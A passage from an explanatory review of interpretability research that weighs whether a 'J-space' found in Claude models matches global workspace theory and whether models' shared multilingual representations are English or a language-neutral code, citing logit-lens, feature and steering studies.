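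Other contributors question the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, point out that the J-space's directions run through the same units as everything else, whereas their theory predicts neurons with a special anatomy. No list of units that a localiser produced could therefore isolate the J-space. Butlin and colleagues note that the workspace in the theory sends information to separate specialised modules, which the Anthropic study did not find. Whether or not "global workspace" is the right name, the swaps still show that different operations can use the same representation.

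### English, or a common code that looks like English?

Many of these tests relied on English words to interpret or change a model's activity. The models may translate everything into English because they learned mostly from English text, or the methods may return English words because they have to return something from the vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the language of the readout depends on the training data. They used the logit lens, a simpler relative of the J-lens. It applies a model's output step directly to a middle layer to show which tokens score highest. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English.

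Evidence from BLOOM suggests that languages may share a common code even when no language is dominant. Its middle layers were not close to any one language, and the best-scoring tokens were usually symbols with no clear meaning, yet translations still produced similar activity. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a sentence and its translation can share numerals, names and punctuation, which a comparison with unrelated sentences does not control for. BLOOM also did little better than chance in the one test that kept the words the same and changed who did what.

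Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active in several languages. They did not use the output vocabulary to define these features, so the vocabulary cannot have created the overlap. But the features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional language-specific features. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is its default output.

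Interventions with English words don't settle the question either. In the workspace study, the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active while Sonnet 4.5 worked out the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from the word for "big" to the word for "long". Either the model used an English word as an intermediate step, or it used a shared concept that the J-lens labels in English. The shared concept would be more plausible if steering Chinese text with Spanish words worked as well as steering it with English ones.

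The J-lens provides one direction for each token, so the vocabulary also limits what it can find. Nanda points out that many models split "22" into two tokens even though they probably represent the number as one concept. This may be why swaps of number words often failed, but it is also possible that the model handles small numbers outside the workspace.

There is some evidence that the token directions only approximate the ones the model uses. The workspace researchers found that MLPs across much of the middle of the network amplified J-lens directions by up to about ten times as much as random ones. In the earlier part of that range, the MLPs amplified the sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space even more. The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the model's real shared directions because they do not have to correspond to single tokens.
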